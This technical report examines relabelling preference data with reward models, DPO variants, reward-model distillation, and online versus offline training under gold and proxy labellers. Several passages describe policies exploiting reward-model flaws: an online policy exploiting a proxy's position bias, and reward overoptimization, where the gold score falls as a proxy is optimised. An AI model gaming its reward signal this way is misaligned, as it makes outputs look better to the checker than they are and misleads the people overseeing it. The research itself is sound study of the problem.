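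Polished formatting is another source of bias. The benchmark RM-Bench tests for this by comparing correct responses with subtly flawed ones and varying how polished each looks (*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, 2026). The correct response has the more elaborate style in the easy subset, and the flawed one does in the hard subset. *WildReward* (2026) gives results for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a reward model that scores 94.3% on RewardBench. Its accuracy on RM-Bench is 88.9% on the easy subset, 71.9% when the styles match and 42.1% on the hard subset. Relabelling similar hard pairs with this model would mark the flawed response as chosen more often than not.

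Random noise in the labels can strengthen a reward model's bias toward longer responses. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF and found that the correlation between response length and score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 when half of them were randomly swapped. With half swapped, the labels carry no information about which response is better, but the model still scored responses partly by length.

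The original labels can have systematic errors too. Wu points to a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labelled. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. A reward model trained on the faulty labels could have learned any pattern in those errors and reproduced it when relabelling the data.

### Strength of preference and knowledge of the pair

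Most preference datasets record only which response an annotator chose, not how strongly they preferred it. Annotators can also rate the strength, as they did for *HelpSteer3-Preference* on a six-step scale from "much better" to "much worse". The difference between a reward model's scores for two responses always gives both the preferred response and the strength of the preference.

This strength is useful because reward models make fewer mistakes on pairs where they are confident. The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* samples many scores for each response, which measures uncertainty directly. Dropping the 30% of benchmark pairs with the most uncertain rankings raised its accuracy from 80.8% to 88.1% on helpfulness and from 74.0% to 78.5% on harmlessness.

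An ordinary score difference is less reliable. For reward models trained on UltraFeedback, Shen and colleagues measured an average gap of about 18 percentage points between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Flipping 30% of the labels made the predictions less extreme and reduced the gap to about 9 points. A probability of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because it may mean that annotators have no preference or that half of them strongly prefer each response.

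Human labels can reflect knowledge that the reward model lacks. The HelpSteer3 annotators could search the web to check facts, and those who judged code needed software engineering experience. An annotator might reject a fluent answer after finding that its central claim is false. A reward model that has never learned the fact may reverse that label because the answer reads well.

A reward model may also lack knowledge about the person asking. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests models on pairs where the right choice depends on an individual user's requirements. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every domain, although accuracy was nearly perfect when the judge had the user's actual criteria. The user's own choice would reflect those criteria, and relabelling with a general reward model could erase that information.

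### How accurate reward models are now

Benchmarks measure reward models against either checkable answers or human choices. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses checkable answers. For most prompts, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one correct response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. The best model, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series of Liu and colleagues, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at recognising on-topic answers, 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% at checking precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. A developer who relied on the average would miss how much worse the model's labels are for some kinds of prompt.

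Three studies from 2026 compare models' judgments with people's. *DualEval* tested a public and a proprietary reward model on chats in which people had picked a clear winner. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* used readers' votes on creative writing. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, three raters judged each of 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues, and a language model scored the same dialogues.

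| Study | Human choices | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| *Diffusion Reward Models* | PPE, a benchmark of human preferences | 52–71%, depending on the model |
| *DualEval* | Chats with a clear winner | 57–71% for the public model, 72–88% for the proprietary one, depending on the topic |
| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* | Votes on creative writing | 79% |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Majority of three raters on dementia care | 81% |

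A reward model's rate of agreement with human labels does not directly measure its accuracy, because the human labels contain errors too. Suppose that people are wrong 25% of the time, the model is wrong 20% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 65% of the time. A model with 65% agreement may therefore be more accurate than the labels used to test it. It may also be less accurate, since a model that has learned the annotators' biases will agree with them even where those biases led them to the wrong choice. Finding out which is more accurate requires a more reliable judgement of the same pairs.

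### Whether a model can tell which labels are wrong

If a model could identify the wrong human labels, relabelling could change only those and keep the rest. GPT-4 disagreed with the human labels that Wang and colleagues' ten reward models most strongly contradicted, which suggests that models can do this to some extent in extreme cases. Wrong labels are much harder to identify when the two responses are close in quality.

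Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, derived a limit that applies even to a detector with perfect knowledge of the true preferences. If a label is equally likely to be intact or flipped, and the true score difference is d, the lowest possible rate of mistakes in deciding which is

1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

The probability that an honest annotator picks the lower-scoring response falls from 50% at a score difference of 0 to 27% at 1 and 5% at 3. When two responses are almost equally good, an honest annotator may choose either, so a flipped label doesn't stand out. Recovering every flipped label in a dataset of n pairs requires score differences of about log n or more. For 20,000 pairs that is about 10, where an honest annotator would pick the lower-scoring response only about once in 20,000 times.

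Two recent methods try to find flipped labels using the same formula. If the policy gives the recorded choice probability p, and the label has a chance ε of being flipped, the probability of seeing that label is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). An ε of 0 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 makes the pair uninformative, and anything above 0.5 pushes the policy towards the rejected response. The methods differ in how they estimate ε.

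Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use features of each response pair to predict how likely its label is to have been flipped. Their method, FA-DPO, uses the responses' lengths, how unlikely their text is under the policy, and the gap between the policy's implicit rewards for them. After a warm-up, it alternates between updating this flip predictor and updating the policy. To test the method, they generated a random rule based on such features and flipped the labels of the pairs most likely to flip under that rule, up to 40% of the data. They then gave the predictor only the length features, so that it would not match the rule exactly.

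The experiment on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped measured accuracy, which is how often the policy's implicit reward ranks clean test pairs correctly, and the policy's win rate against the SFT model.

| Model | DPO accuracy | FA-DPO accuracy | DPO win rate | FA-DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 51.9% | 70.8% | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.1% | 78.5% | 35.4% | 59.0% |
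| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0% | 78.9% | 56.1% | 68.5% |

The improvement is large, but the planted errors follow the kind of pattern that the method is designed to detect, and real errors may not. When Xu and colleagues left the UltraFeedback labels unchanged, FA-DPO raised Pythia's accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate was no better than DPO's (66.9% against 67.0%).

Luo and colleagues instead estimate a separate reliability weight, 1 − ε, for each pair. Their method, RW-DPO, starts with ordinary DPO and then compares each label with the policy's ranking. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the policy's ranking contradicts the label strongly enough. They compared it with *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), which also uses the policy's ranking but divides each pair's training signal among three possibilities: the label is right, it is reversed, or the pair is a tie.

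Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs after randomly flipping 10, 20 or 30% of the labels. They withheld the list of flipped pairs from the methods and used it afterwards to check how much of each method's correction fell on those pairs. They measured correction as the weight a method places on the reversed label. If a method spread its corrections at random, the share on flipped pairs would equal the flip rate. The win rates are against DPO trained on the unflipped labels, with a reward model as judge.

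| Labels flipped | DPO win rate | PLC-DPO win rate | RW-DPO win rate | PLC-DPO correction on flipped pairs | RW-DPO correction on flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% | 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 20% | 43% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% | 30% | 51% |

PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance, while RW-DPO's fell on them 1.7 to 2.6 times as often as chance. The two methods still produced equally good policies, so a better policy is not evidence that a method has identified the mislabelled pairs. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been flipped, with win rates of 53.8% and 52.8%. Part of their advantage may therefore come from weakening the training signal in general.

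RW-DPO's detection of flipped labels was still far from reliable. It reduced the weight of about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11 to 13% of the others. With 10% of labels flipped, only 24% of the pairs it down-weighted were real flips. In a simulation with a simple linear model and flips only on clear-cut pairs, it caught 95% of the flips, and 91% of the pairs it down-weighted were real flips, so the language model's rankings are a much weaker guide to which labels are wrong.

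Cho and colleagues report a more favourable result for PLC-DPO. With 20% of labels corrupted, PLC-DPO gave a flipped pair a higher weight for "reversed" than an unflipped one about 73% of the time. Luo and colleagues measured the total correction, recomputed from the final policy, so the two tests measure different things and don't settle how well PLC-DPO detects flips during training. Cho and colleagues warn against using its weights to audit the dataset.

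### When relabelling lowers the error rate

Relabelling every pair lowers the average error rate whenever the reward model is wrong less often than the people were. Suppose the human labels are wrong on 25% of 10,000 pairs and the model's labels are wrong on 20%, with independent errors. Relabelling corrects 2,000 of the 2,500 wrong human labels and leaves the other 500 wrong, but it also replaces 1,500 correct labels with wrong ones. The total number of wrong labels falls from 2,500 to 2,000.

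The average can hide a concentration of errors. Suppose that 2,000 of the prompts contain exact instructions, which the reward model judges badly:

| Prompts | Human labels wrong | Model labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 with exact instructions | 25% | 60% |
| 8,000 others | 25% | 10% |
| All 10,000 | 25% | 20% |

At the first step of DPO, each hard label pushes the policy with strength 0.5. If a fraction e of the labels for similar prompts is wrong, the pushes partly cancel, leaving an average of 0.5 × (1 − 2e) towards the better response. With human labels, this average is 0.25 for both kinds of prompt, so the errors slow learning but don't reverse it. With the model's labels, the average rises to 0.40 on the ordinary prompts but falls to −0.10 on the exact instructions, where the policy learns to prefer the worse response. More data of the same kind helps average out scattered errors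 but reinforces clustered ones. The policy may also apply the preferences it learns to new prompts, for example by favouring polished answers that ignore a constraint.

In simulations by Luo and colleagues, DPO learned a less accurate preference direction when label flips depended on a feature unrelated to quality than when they were random. The angle between the learned and true directions, averaged over flip rates from 10 to 40%, was 0.591 radians (about 34 degrees) with feature-dependent flips and 0.383 radians (about 22 degrees) with random ones. The simulation with feature-dependent flips also used features with a skewed distribution, but this alone made little difference, since training on the correct labels gave an error of about 0.15 radians in both simulations.

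Errors can also cluster by difficulty, since people and reward models are least reliable on close pairs. Wu swapped 30% of the HH-RLHF labels before training reward models. Swapping the pairs with the largest score gaps left most of the reward signal intact, but swapping those with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. An overall error rate can therefore understate the damage.

A developer can avoid some of this harm by relabelling only the kinds of prompt where the model is more accurate than people. In the example, keeping the human labels for exact instructions and replacing the rest leaves 500 + 800 = 1,300 wrong labels, or 13%, compared with 20% after relabelling everything. The developer has to know how accurate both kinds of label are on each kind of prompt, which requires carefully checking the labels on a sample of prompts of each kind.

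## Policies trained on stored text with reward-model labels

Better labels are useful only if they lead to a better policy. How well a policy trained on relabelled pairs performs depends partly on whether the loss uses the size of the reward model's score difference or only which response scored higher.

### Why hard labels have no finite optimum

Hard relabelling marks A as chosen in the earlier pair, which had scores of 1.2 and 0.5. The DPO loss then falls as z, the policy's scaled gap between the responses, increases, and it never reaches a minimum. The loss is 0.40 at z = 0.7, 0.05 at z = 3 and 0.00005 at z = 10.

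Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove this for a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair and the policy can set the probability of each response separately. Each pair is then a separate problem, and the best value of z is infinite for all of them. Raising β changes how far the probabilities have to move to produce a given z, which can slow the drift but not stop it. Real policies share parameters across responses, and developers stop training after an epoch or two, so the gap stays finite. But most datasets have only one judgement per pair and the policy has billions of parameters, so Fisch and colleagues consider the assumption fairly realistic.

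The problem arises because the pair has only one judgement. If a hundred people judged it and 67 chose A, the sum of their losses would be lowest at a finite z. A single hard label has the same effect as a unanimous vote, so the loss has no minimum at any finite z.

Lambert notes that the gap can also grow while both probabilities fall. Suppose β is 0.1, A becomes a hundred times less likely, and B becomes a million times less likely. Then z rises from 0 to 0.92, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.34. In the extreme case, the policy gives almost no probability to any response in the dataset and nearly all of it to text that nobody has judged. Fisch and colleagues illustrate this with a toy policy that ignores word order, in which DPO shifts probability from the chosen response to strings that repeat the word that most distinguishes that response from the rejected one.

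Hard relabelling can correct a label that points the wrong way, but it leaves these problems in place.

### The optimum for a soft label

The derivative of the soft-label loss, σ(z) − q, is zero when σ(z) = q, which gives

z = log( q / (1 − q) )

The right-hand side is the log-odds of q. The second derivative, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), is always positive, so this is the only minimum. For q = 0.668, the log-odds equal the score difference of 0.7, because taking the log-odds inverts the Bradley-Terry formula.

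A modest preference can require a large change in the policy. With β = 0.1, a z of 0.7 means that the ratio of A's probability to B's is about 1,100 (e⁷) times its value under the reference policy. In responses of several hundred tokens, that change is spread over many small adjustments.

Labels very close to 0 or 1 bring back much of the original problem. Most labels from the reward model that Wang and colleagues trained for a long time were this extreme. The target is 6.9 for a label of 0.999 and 13.8 for 0.999999.

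### Matching the score difference directly

Reward-model distillation skips the conversion to a probability. It trains the policy so that its own gap between the responses matches the reward model's:

L = ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) − z )²

The loss is zero when z equals the score difference, so the optimum for this pair is again 0.7. Swapping A and B changes nothing, and the method doesn't require a record of which response a person chose. Once there is a reward model, the method can also use pairs that nobody has labelled.

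Soft labels and distillation have the same optimum for a single pair, but they approach it at different rates. Suppose the scores differ by 6. As z rises from 0 to 4, the strength of the soft-label update falls from 0.498 to 0.016, so the last part of the gap closes very slowly. The distillation update shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance, from 12 to 4. When many pairs share the same parameters, distillation therefore gives more weight to pairs with large score differences, including any whose difference the reward model has badly overestimated.

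Fisch and colleagues compare distillation with DPO and with identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO that, like distillation, uses a squared loss but gives every pair the same target.

| Method | Target z if the scores differ by 0.7 | Target z if they differ by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with hard reward-model labels | Infinite | Infinite |
| IPO | A fixed constant | The same constant |
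| DPO with soft reward-model labels | 0.7 | 3 |
| Distillation | 0.7 | 3 |

Fixed targets can contradict one another. If people prefer response 3 to response 2 and response 2 to response 1, IPO with a target of c puts responses 3 and 1 a distance of 2c apart. Adding the judgement that 3 is better than 1 reduces that distance to 1.33c, even though it should make the ranking more certain. A reward model's targets can't conflict like this, because each is the difference between two scores, so the target for 3 over 1 always equals the sum of the other two.

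Distillation would make fresh text unnecessary if the training pairs covered every possible response to every prompt. Fisch and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest distillation loss would then also be the target of reinforcement learning against the same reward model. The ideal policy from the first section, which is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), matches every score difference and so has a loss of zero. Any policy with zero loss must have the same probability ratio between every two responses as the ideal policy, and since probabilities add up to one, it must be the ideal policy.

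A stored dataset usually has two responses per prompt, which fixes only the ratio between their probabilities. Both probabilities can fall as long as that ratio stays right. To limit this, Fisch and colleagues also tested a version they call pessimistic, which adds a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. It reduced the fall in both probabilities and the growth of the KL divergence.

### Whether the finite optimum improves the policy

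A finite target does not by itself produce better responses. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares hard and soft labels from the same labeller on the same text. Google's PaLM 2-L model was given both responses in each pair. The soft label was the probability it assigned to each being better, and the hard label was that probability rounded. The policies were versions of the smaller PaLM 2-XS.

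The third method in the comparison, geometric averaging, multiplies z by 2q − 1 inside the ordinary DPO loss. This factor is 0.9 for a label of 0.95, 0.34 for the example pair and 0 for an even split. At the first step, geometric averaging and soft-label DPO both push the example pair with a strength of 0.168. Soft-label DPO stops pushing once z reaches 0.7, but geometric averaging still pushes with a strength of 0.15 at that point, and its optimal z is infinite.

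The table gives win rates against responses written by PaLM 2-L, which was also the judge.

| Dataset | Before preference training | Hard labels | Soft labels | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.2% | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 62.6% | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 62.8% | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans | 47.7% | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |

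Soft labels did worse than hard labels on three of the four datasets, and geometric averaging did best on all four. This suggests that giving less weight to close pairs helped and that stopping at a finite gap did not.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* attributes this to the difference between predicting preferences and writing text. On the plans, soft-label DPO was on average the best of the three at predicting which of two responses the labeller would prefer, even though its own responses were worse. The tested policies always generated the most likely next token, so if the reference policy strongly favours a mediocre response, a correct but modest score difference may not be enough to make the trained policy generate a better one. A smaller β would allow a larger change for the same score difference, so the result may depend partly on how well β suits each loss.

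All the runs in this experiment used PaLM 2-L's labels, so it doesn't show how relabelling compares with using the original labels. Some of the text was also new. Nearly all the labels on the original pairs were above 0.95, so the researchers paired existing responses with new ones from PaLM 2-L to get less certain labels.

### Distillation under a length bias

Fisch and colleagues ran a more controlled test using summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on the dataset's human preferences and used it as an oracle in place of human judgement. They replaced every human label with the oracle's and later used the same oracle to score the trained policies. In this report's terms, the oracle is the gold model and its labels are the original labels.

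After this step, the longer summary was preferred in 61% of pairs, where "longer" meant at least 10% more tokens. Fisch and colleagues then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which this share ranged from 20% to 80% in steps of 10 percentage points. From the 20% set, a policy could easily learn that short summaries are better, although the oracle tends to favour long ones.

For each set, the researchers trained a new reward model on only those 30,000 pairs and distilled it into a policy using the same pairs, so the reward model had no preference information that DPO and IPO lacked. All the models started from PaLM 2-XS. For each method, they chose the value of β, or its equivalent in IPO, that performed best on separate validation data.

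They also tested an ensemble of five reward models. From each training set they drew five subsets, in which the share of pairs favouring the longer summary ranged from 20% to 80%, and trained one reward model on each. The policy then learned from whichever model best matched its own implicit reward, with the pessimistic penalty added. All five models were frozen, but the one supplying the targets could change as the policy changed.

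Every method improved on the starting policy at every level of bias. Where the longer summary was preferred in half of the pairs or fewer, all the distillation methods beat both DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. Where it was preferred in 70 or 80% of pairs, distillation from a single reward model did best, again with a significant advantage over DPO and IPO. The claims of significance don't cover the 60% set, which is closest to the natural share. Ordinary DPO with the pessimistic penalty added did not match distillation, so the penalty alone can't explain the gains.

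The recorded labels already agreed with the oracle that judged the policies, so any label the new reward model reversed would have been wrong. The gain must therefore have come from the size of its score differences or from their effect on training. IPO also avoids infinite gaps by setting a finite target, but it uses the same target for every pair. Its weaker results suggest that a finite target was not enough and that varying the target between pairs helped.

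The ensemble succeeded because it gave the policy targets without the bias of its own training data. When the training pairs favoured short summaries, the policy mostly matched reward models trained on subsets that favoured long ones, and vice versa. But Fisch and colleagues knew that length was the problem and built the subsets around it, which a developer who doesn't know which feature is misleading can't do. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single reward model's training run gave no gain. This is mild evidence that refreshing labels with successive versions of a reward model would help little if the model has learned nothing new.

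### A small gain on ordinary human labels

Fisch and colleagues also tested distillation on Anthropic's helpfulness data without adding any bias. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged the responses.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO against the starting policy | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| Distillation against the starting policy | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| Ensemble against the starting policy | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
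| Distillation against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |
| Ensemble against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |

Distillation's win rate against the starting policy was 1.4 points higher than DPO's, but the two tied when the judge compared them directly. This experiment is close to the relabelling half of the three-way test in the first section, since it uses stored text, a reward model trained on the same preferences and a separate judge. It has no online run, so it can't show what share of the online advantage relabelling recovers, but it suggests that relabelling gains little over DPO on this dataset.

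Random errors largely cancel in DPO, just as they do in a reward model, so this result is compatible with the agreement rates in the previous section, which imply that about a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. Relabelling with a reward model trained on the same data repeats the averaging that DPO already does, so it can improve the policy only if the reward model does it better. Yeh and Li found mostly lower scores after flipping labels, which fits this explanation.

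### Re-annotated public datasets

Several research groups have rescored public preference datasets, most often UltraFeedback, which contains four responses to each prompt from various language models, all scored by GPT-4. The widely used binarized version has about 64,000 pairs. In each pair, the chosen response is the one with the highest score, and the rejected response is picked at random from the other three.

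In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored UltraFeedback and four other datasets with FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. On four of the five, including UltraFeedback, FsfairX gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70 to 80% of pairs. Hard relabelling would therefore reverse 13,000 to 19,000 of UltraFeedback's labels. Agreement was higher on the fifth dataset, which contains only code, perhaps because syntax errors and missing features are easier to recognise. On HelpSteer, most score differences were close to zero, so many of the disagreements probably concern responses of similar quality.

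Djuhera and colleagues removed the contradicted pairs instead of flipping them. Their first mixture kept pairs from all five datasets if the prompt was well written, the task was not trivially easy and FsfairX agreed with the label, and it also set a minimum score for the chosen response. They compared policies trained on this mixture with policies trained on TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets, using the average score on 14 benchmarks:

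| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| First mixture, 170,000 pairs | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| Final mixture, 190,000 pairs | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The first mixture was only slightly better than TuluDPO overall and was worse at following instructions and writing code. Most of the improvement came after the researchers added 20,000 more pairs to restore the balance of tasks. In separate tests, filtering by reward, prompt quality or task alone was not enough. The mixture also changed which prompts and responses the policy trained on, so these scores don't isolate the effect of relabelling.

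FsfairX was trained on a broad collection of preference datasets, so part of any gain from relabelling with it would come from information outside the dataset being relabelled, as with Yeh and Li's committee of public reward models. That is a good reason to relabel, but an online run using the same reward model would benefit from the information too.

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) uses PairRM, a model that compares two responses directly, to label pairs sampled from the current policy and to relabel the stored UltraFeedback pairs, which GPT-4 had originally labelled. Because both sets have the same labeller, the design isolates the effect of the text. Isolating the effect of the labels would require comparing GPT-4's labels with PairRM's on the stored pairs.

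Other methods keep the original choice and change only its strength. In its first round of training, *iREPO* (2024) uses the scores stored in UltraFeedback to calculate the log-odds that the chosen response is better, and trains on these instead of on a win or loss. This recovers information lost in binarizing the dataset, without needing a new labeller. *SP^2DPO* (2026) has several language models rate how large the difference in quality is and uses the result to set a separate β for each pair. The rest of DPO stays the same, so the label is still hard and the optimal margin is still infinite, but some pairs now influence training more than others.

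If a dataset stores more than two responses per prompt, a reward model can also change which responses form the pair. *Dr. SoW* (2024) used 32 stored responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, all written by the starting policy, and varied only the reward function. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and a random response from the rest, subject to a length limit, became the rejected one. Two reward functions can pick different responses from the same 32, so the policies may train on different text. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also scores all the available responses with a reward model before regrouping them, and reports that this produced better DPO policies than the other selection methods it tried, a gain that combines the effects of better labels and a better choice of text.

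### Reward-model labels on the starting model's own text

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which the stored text was on-policy at the start of training. They used Pythia, a family of small open models, to summarise Reddit posts. The SFT model wrote two summaries for each of about 93,000 posts, and GPT-4o chose the better one. They then used these pairs to train a policy with ordinary offline DPO and, separately, a reward model that started from the same SFT model.

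The reward model then labelled new text in two runs. In the first, the SFT model wrote 25 new summaries for each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became the chosen and rejected responses. DPO on these pairs, starting again from the SFT model, gave roughly the same win rate as offline DPO on GPT-4o's labels. In the second, the policy that had already been through offline DPO wrote the 25 summaries and then trained on the pairs the reward model selected. Its win rate rose further, even though the only new preference labels came from the reward model.

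Swamy and colleagues describe the first of these runs as relabelling the same samples, but the reward model scored new summaries from the same model, so the text matched the stored text only in distribution. Each pair also consisted of the best and worst of 25 summaries, which usually differ more than two random ones, an advantage that ordinary relabelling lacks. Even so, the run only equalled offline DPO. If these results approximate the three-way test, new labels recovered almost none of the online advantage.

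The experiment gave relabelling little chance to do better. GPT-4o supplied the original labels and also judged the final policies, so the reward model had few errors to correct by the judge's standard. The oracle likewise supplied the labels and judged the policies in Fisch and colleagues' summarization test. Tang and colleagues also tested stored pairs labelled by a gold model, which the next section covers. Relabelling might help more when the original annotators were hurried or inconsistent, but the tie on Anthropic's helpfulness data, which people had labelled, gives little reason to expect a large improvement.

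The further gain from the trained policy's own summaries is harder to attribute to the text alone. That run added a second round of training and measured KL divergence from the DPO policy instead of the SFT model, which let the policy move further from where it had started. This version of the experiment had no matching run with a second pass over the stored pairs, though Swamy and colleagues' main comparison did.

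## Fresh text against stored text under controlled labels

Measuring what fresh text contributes requires ruling out better labels as the explanation. Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in May 2024 by giving the stored text the best possible labels and the fresh text worse ones. If the fresh text still gave better results, its labels could not be the reason.

### One gold model and two training routes

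All the models came from Google's T5 family. The pairs came from four public datasets: OpenAI's Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and votes from Chat Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter gold model on the human labels, then used it to relabel every training pair, so that its judgments replaced people's.

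The offline run trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online run first trained a proxy of the same size on those pairs. Then, at each of 4,000 steps, the policy generated two responses to each of 32 prompts, the proxy selected one response from each pair, and the run trained the policy on those selections.

The gold and proxy models take both responses as input and estimate the probability that the first is better. Such models tend to favour one position, and the online policy easily exploited whatever bias remained after training. Tang and colleagues therefore ran each comparison in both orders and kept only the sign of the difference, so all labels in both runs are hard labels.

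The online and offline runs minimised the same IPO loss, but the set-up favoured offline training in two ways. The starting policy had been trained to imitate both the chosen and the rejected response in every pair, so the stored text was already close to what it would generate. Tang and colleagues also tried many offline settings, with three learning rates, three regularisation strengths and runs of 4,000 or 20,000 steps, but used only one configuration for the online runs.

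The gold model judged the policies on 2,048 prompts against an opponent policy trained online with the gold model as labeller. None of the policies being compared had this advantage.

### Why the comparison holds KL equal

The gold-and-proxy design comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on a 6-billion-parameter gold model's labels, then optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell as the policies moved away from their starting point. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score:

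- d(α − b log d) for reinforcement learning
- d(α − b d) for best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score

The constants α and b depend on the proxy and the method. With invented values of 1 and 0.25, the best-of-n formula gives a gold score of 0.75 at a KL of 1, a peak of 1.00 at a KL of 4, and 0.75 again at a KL of 9. Two runs that stop at KLs of 4 and 9 differ in quality even though they lie on the same curve. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting win rate against KL for many checkpoints and comparing whole curves.

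Offline training follows a similar curve, although it has no separate proxy to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to the win rates of policies trained with DPO-like methods. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic fit.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) explains why KL limits how much a policy can improve. In its simplified model, the true rewards of the possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy at a KL of K can improve on the starting policy by at most σ√(2K) on average, which is 2σ at a KL of 2 and 4σ at a KL of 8. A second limit grows only with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. That limit applies less directly to language models, because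 it assumes that a comparison gives no information about any other response, whereas a real proxy generalises to new text.

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimisation algorithms. In their experiments, reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. A policy can also change in ways that increase KL without affecting the proxy score or the gold score. Tang and colleagues reduced this problem by using the same loss in both runs, but training on text from different sources could still lead to different KL for the same improvement.

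### Perfect labels on old text against imperfect labels on new text

Online training generally outperformed offline training at equal KL on all four datasets. It also reached a higher peak on each, so the result doesn't depend on KL being a fair measure. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for Chat Arena and harmlessness.

The offline policy did worse than the online policy despite having better labels. Its labels came from the gold model, which later evaluated the policy, so none of them were wrong by the gold model's standard. The online policy learned from the proxy, which agreed with the gold model on only about 70 to 90% of the proxy's own training pairs and became less accurate as the policy moved away from those pairs.

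Wrong labels partly cancel right ones in IPO's first update, as they do in DPO's. If 80% of the labels are right, the average push towards the better response is 0.6 times as strong as with perfect labels, but the online policy still ended up ahead.

Tang and colleagues did not include the relabelled run from the three-way test, which trains a policy on stored text with the proxy's labels. But the stored labels had no errors for hard relabelling to correct, just as in Fisch and colleagues' test on Reddit summaries. So the online advantage must have come from the text itself or from information that hard labels leave out, such as how strongly the gold model preferred one response.

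### The same pairs in a different order

Fresh text differs from stored text in what it contains and in when the policy sees it. To separate these two differences, Tang and colleagues saved all 128,000 pairs from an online run, with the proxy's labels, and trained new policies on them offline.

Training on the online run's stored data in its original order repeats that run, because the same starting policy receives the same updates. Tang and colleagues confirmed that training statistics stayed within about 0.1% of the original for most of the run and that the final policies performed similarly. But losing one or two batches, or tokenizing the same text differently, made the learning curves diverge sharply.

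They then shuffled the pairs, so the policy saw the same responses with the same labels, but with text from the start, middle and end of the online run mixed together. Except on Chat Arena, most of the online advantage disappeared, and the shuffled runs did little better than ordinary offline training even after a search over settings. The variety of the online responses therefore can't explain the advantage, and neither can the proxy's labels. Under this loss, a response was most useful around the time the policy was likely to write it.

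The test builds on *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021), which paired an active agent that played video games with a passive agent of the same design that learned from the active agent's experience. The passive agent generally failed to learn properly from data that had been sufficient for the active one. After 100 million training steps on 57 Atari games, the two agents would choose different actions in more than 75% of situations on average. These agents learn partly from their own predictions of future reward, which IPO does not do, so Tang and colleagues had some reason to expect a smaller effect in language models.

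Tang and colleagues varied the amount of shuffling and found that performance stayed the same when it was light and fell substantially only beyond a certain point. The responses can therefore come from a slightly outdated copy of the policy, which makes it practical to generate them in large batches.

### Good responses from a later policy

Training on stored text might also do badly because the responses are mediocre. Tang and colleagues tested this by using the finished online policy, which had a very high win rate, to write both responses to every prompt. They labelled the new pairs with the gold model, then trained a fresh copy of the starting policy on them offline for 20,000 steps at several learning rates.

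The new policy was trained on excellent responses with perfect labels, but it improved only slightly on the starting policy and remained far worse than the policy that had written the responses. In theory, the best solution to the offline IPO problem improves on the policy that supplied the data if that policy gives every possible response some probability. Tang and colleagues suggest that this condition fails in practice because the policy covers only a small part of the possible text.

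Two more datasets tested whether distance from the starting policy or contrast between the responses mattered more. All four datasets used the same prompts and the gold model's labels, so the differences in this table come from the responses.

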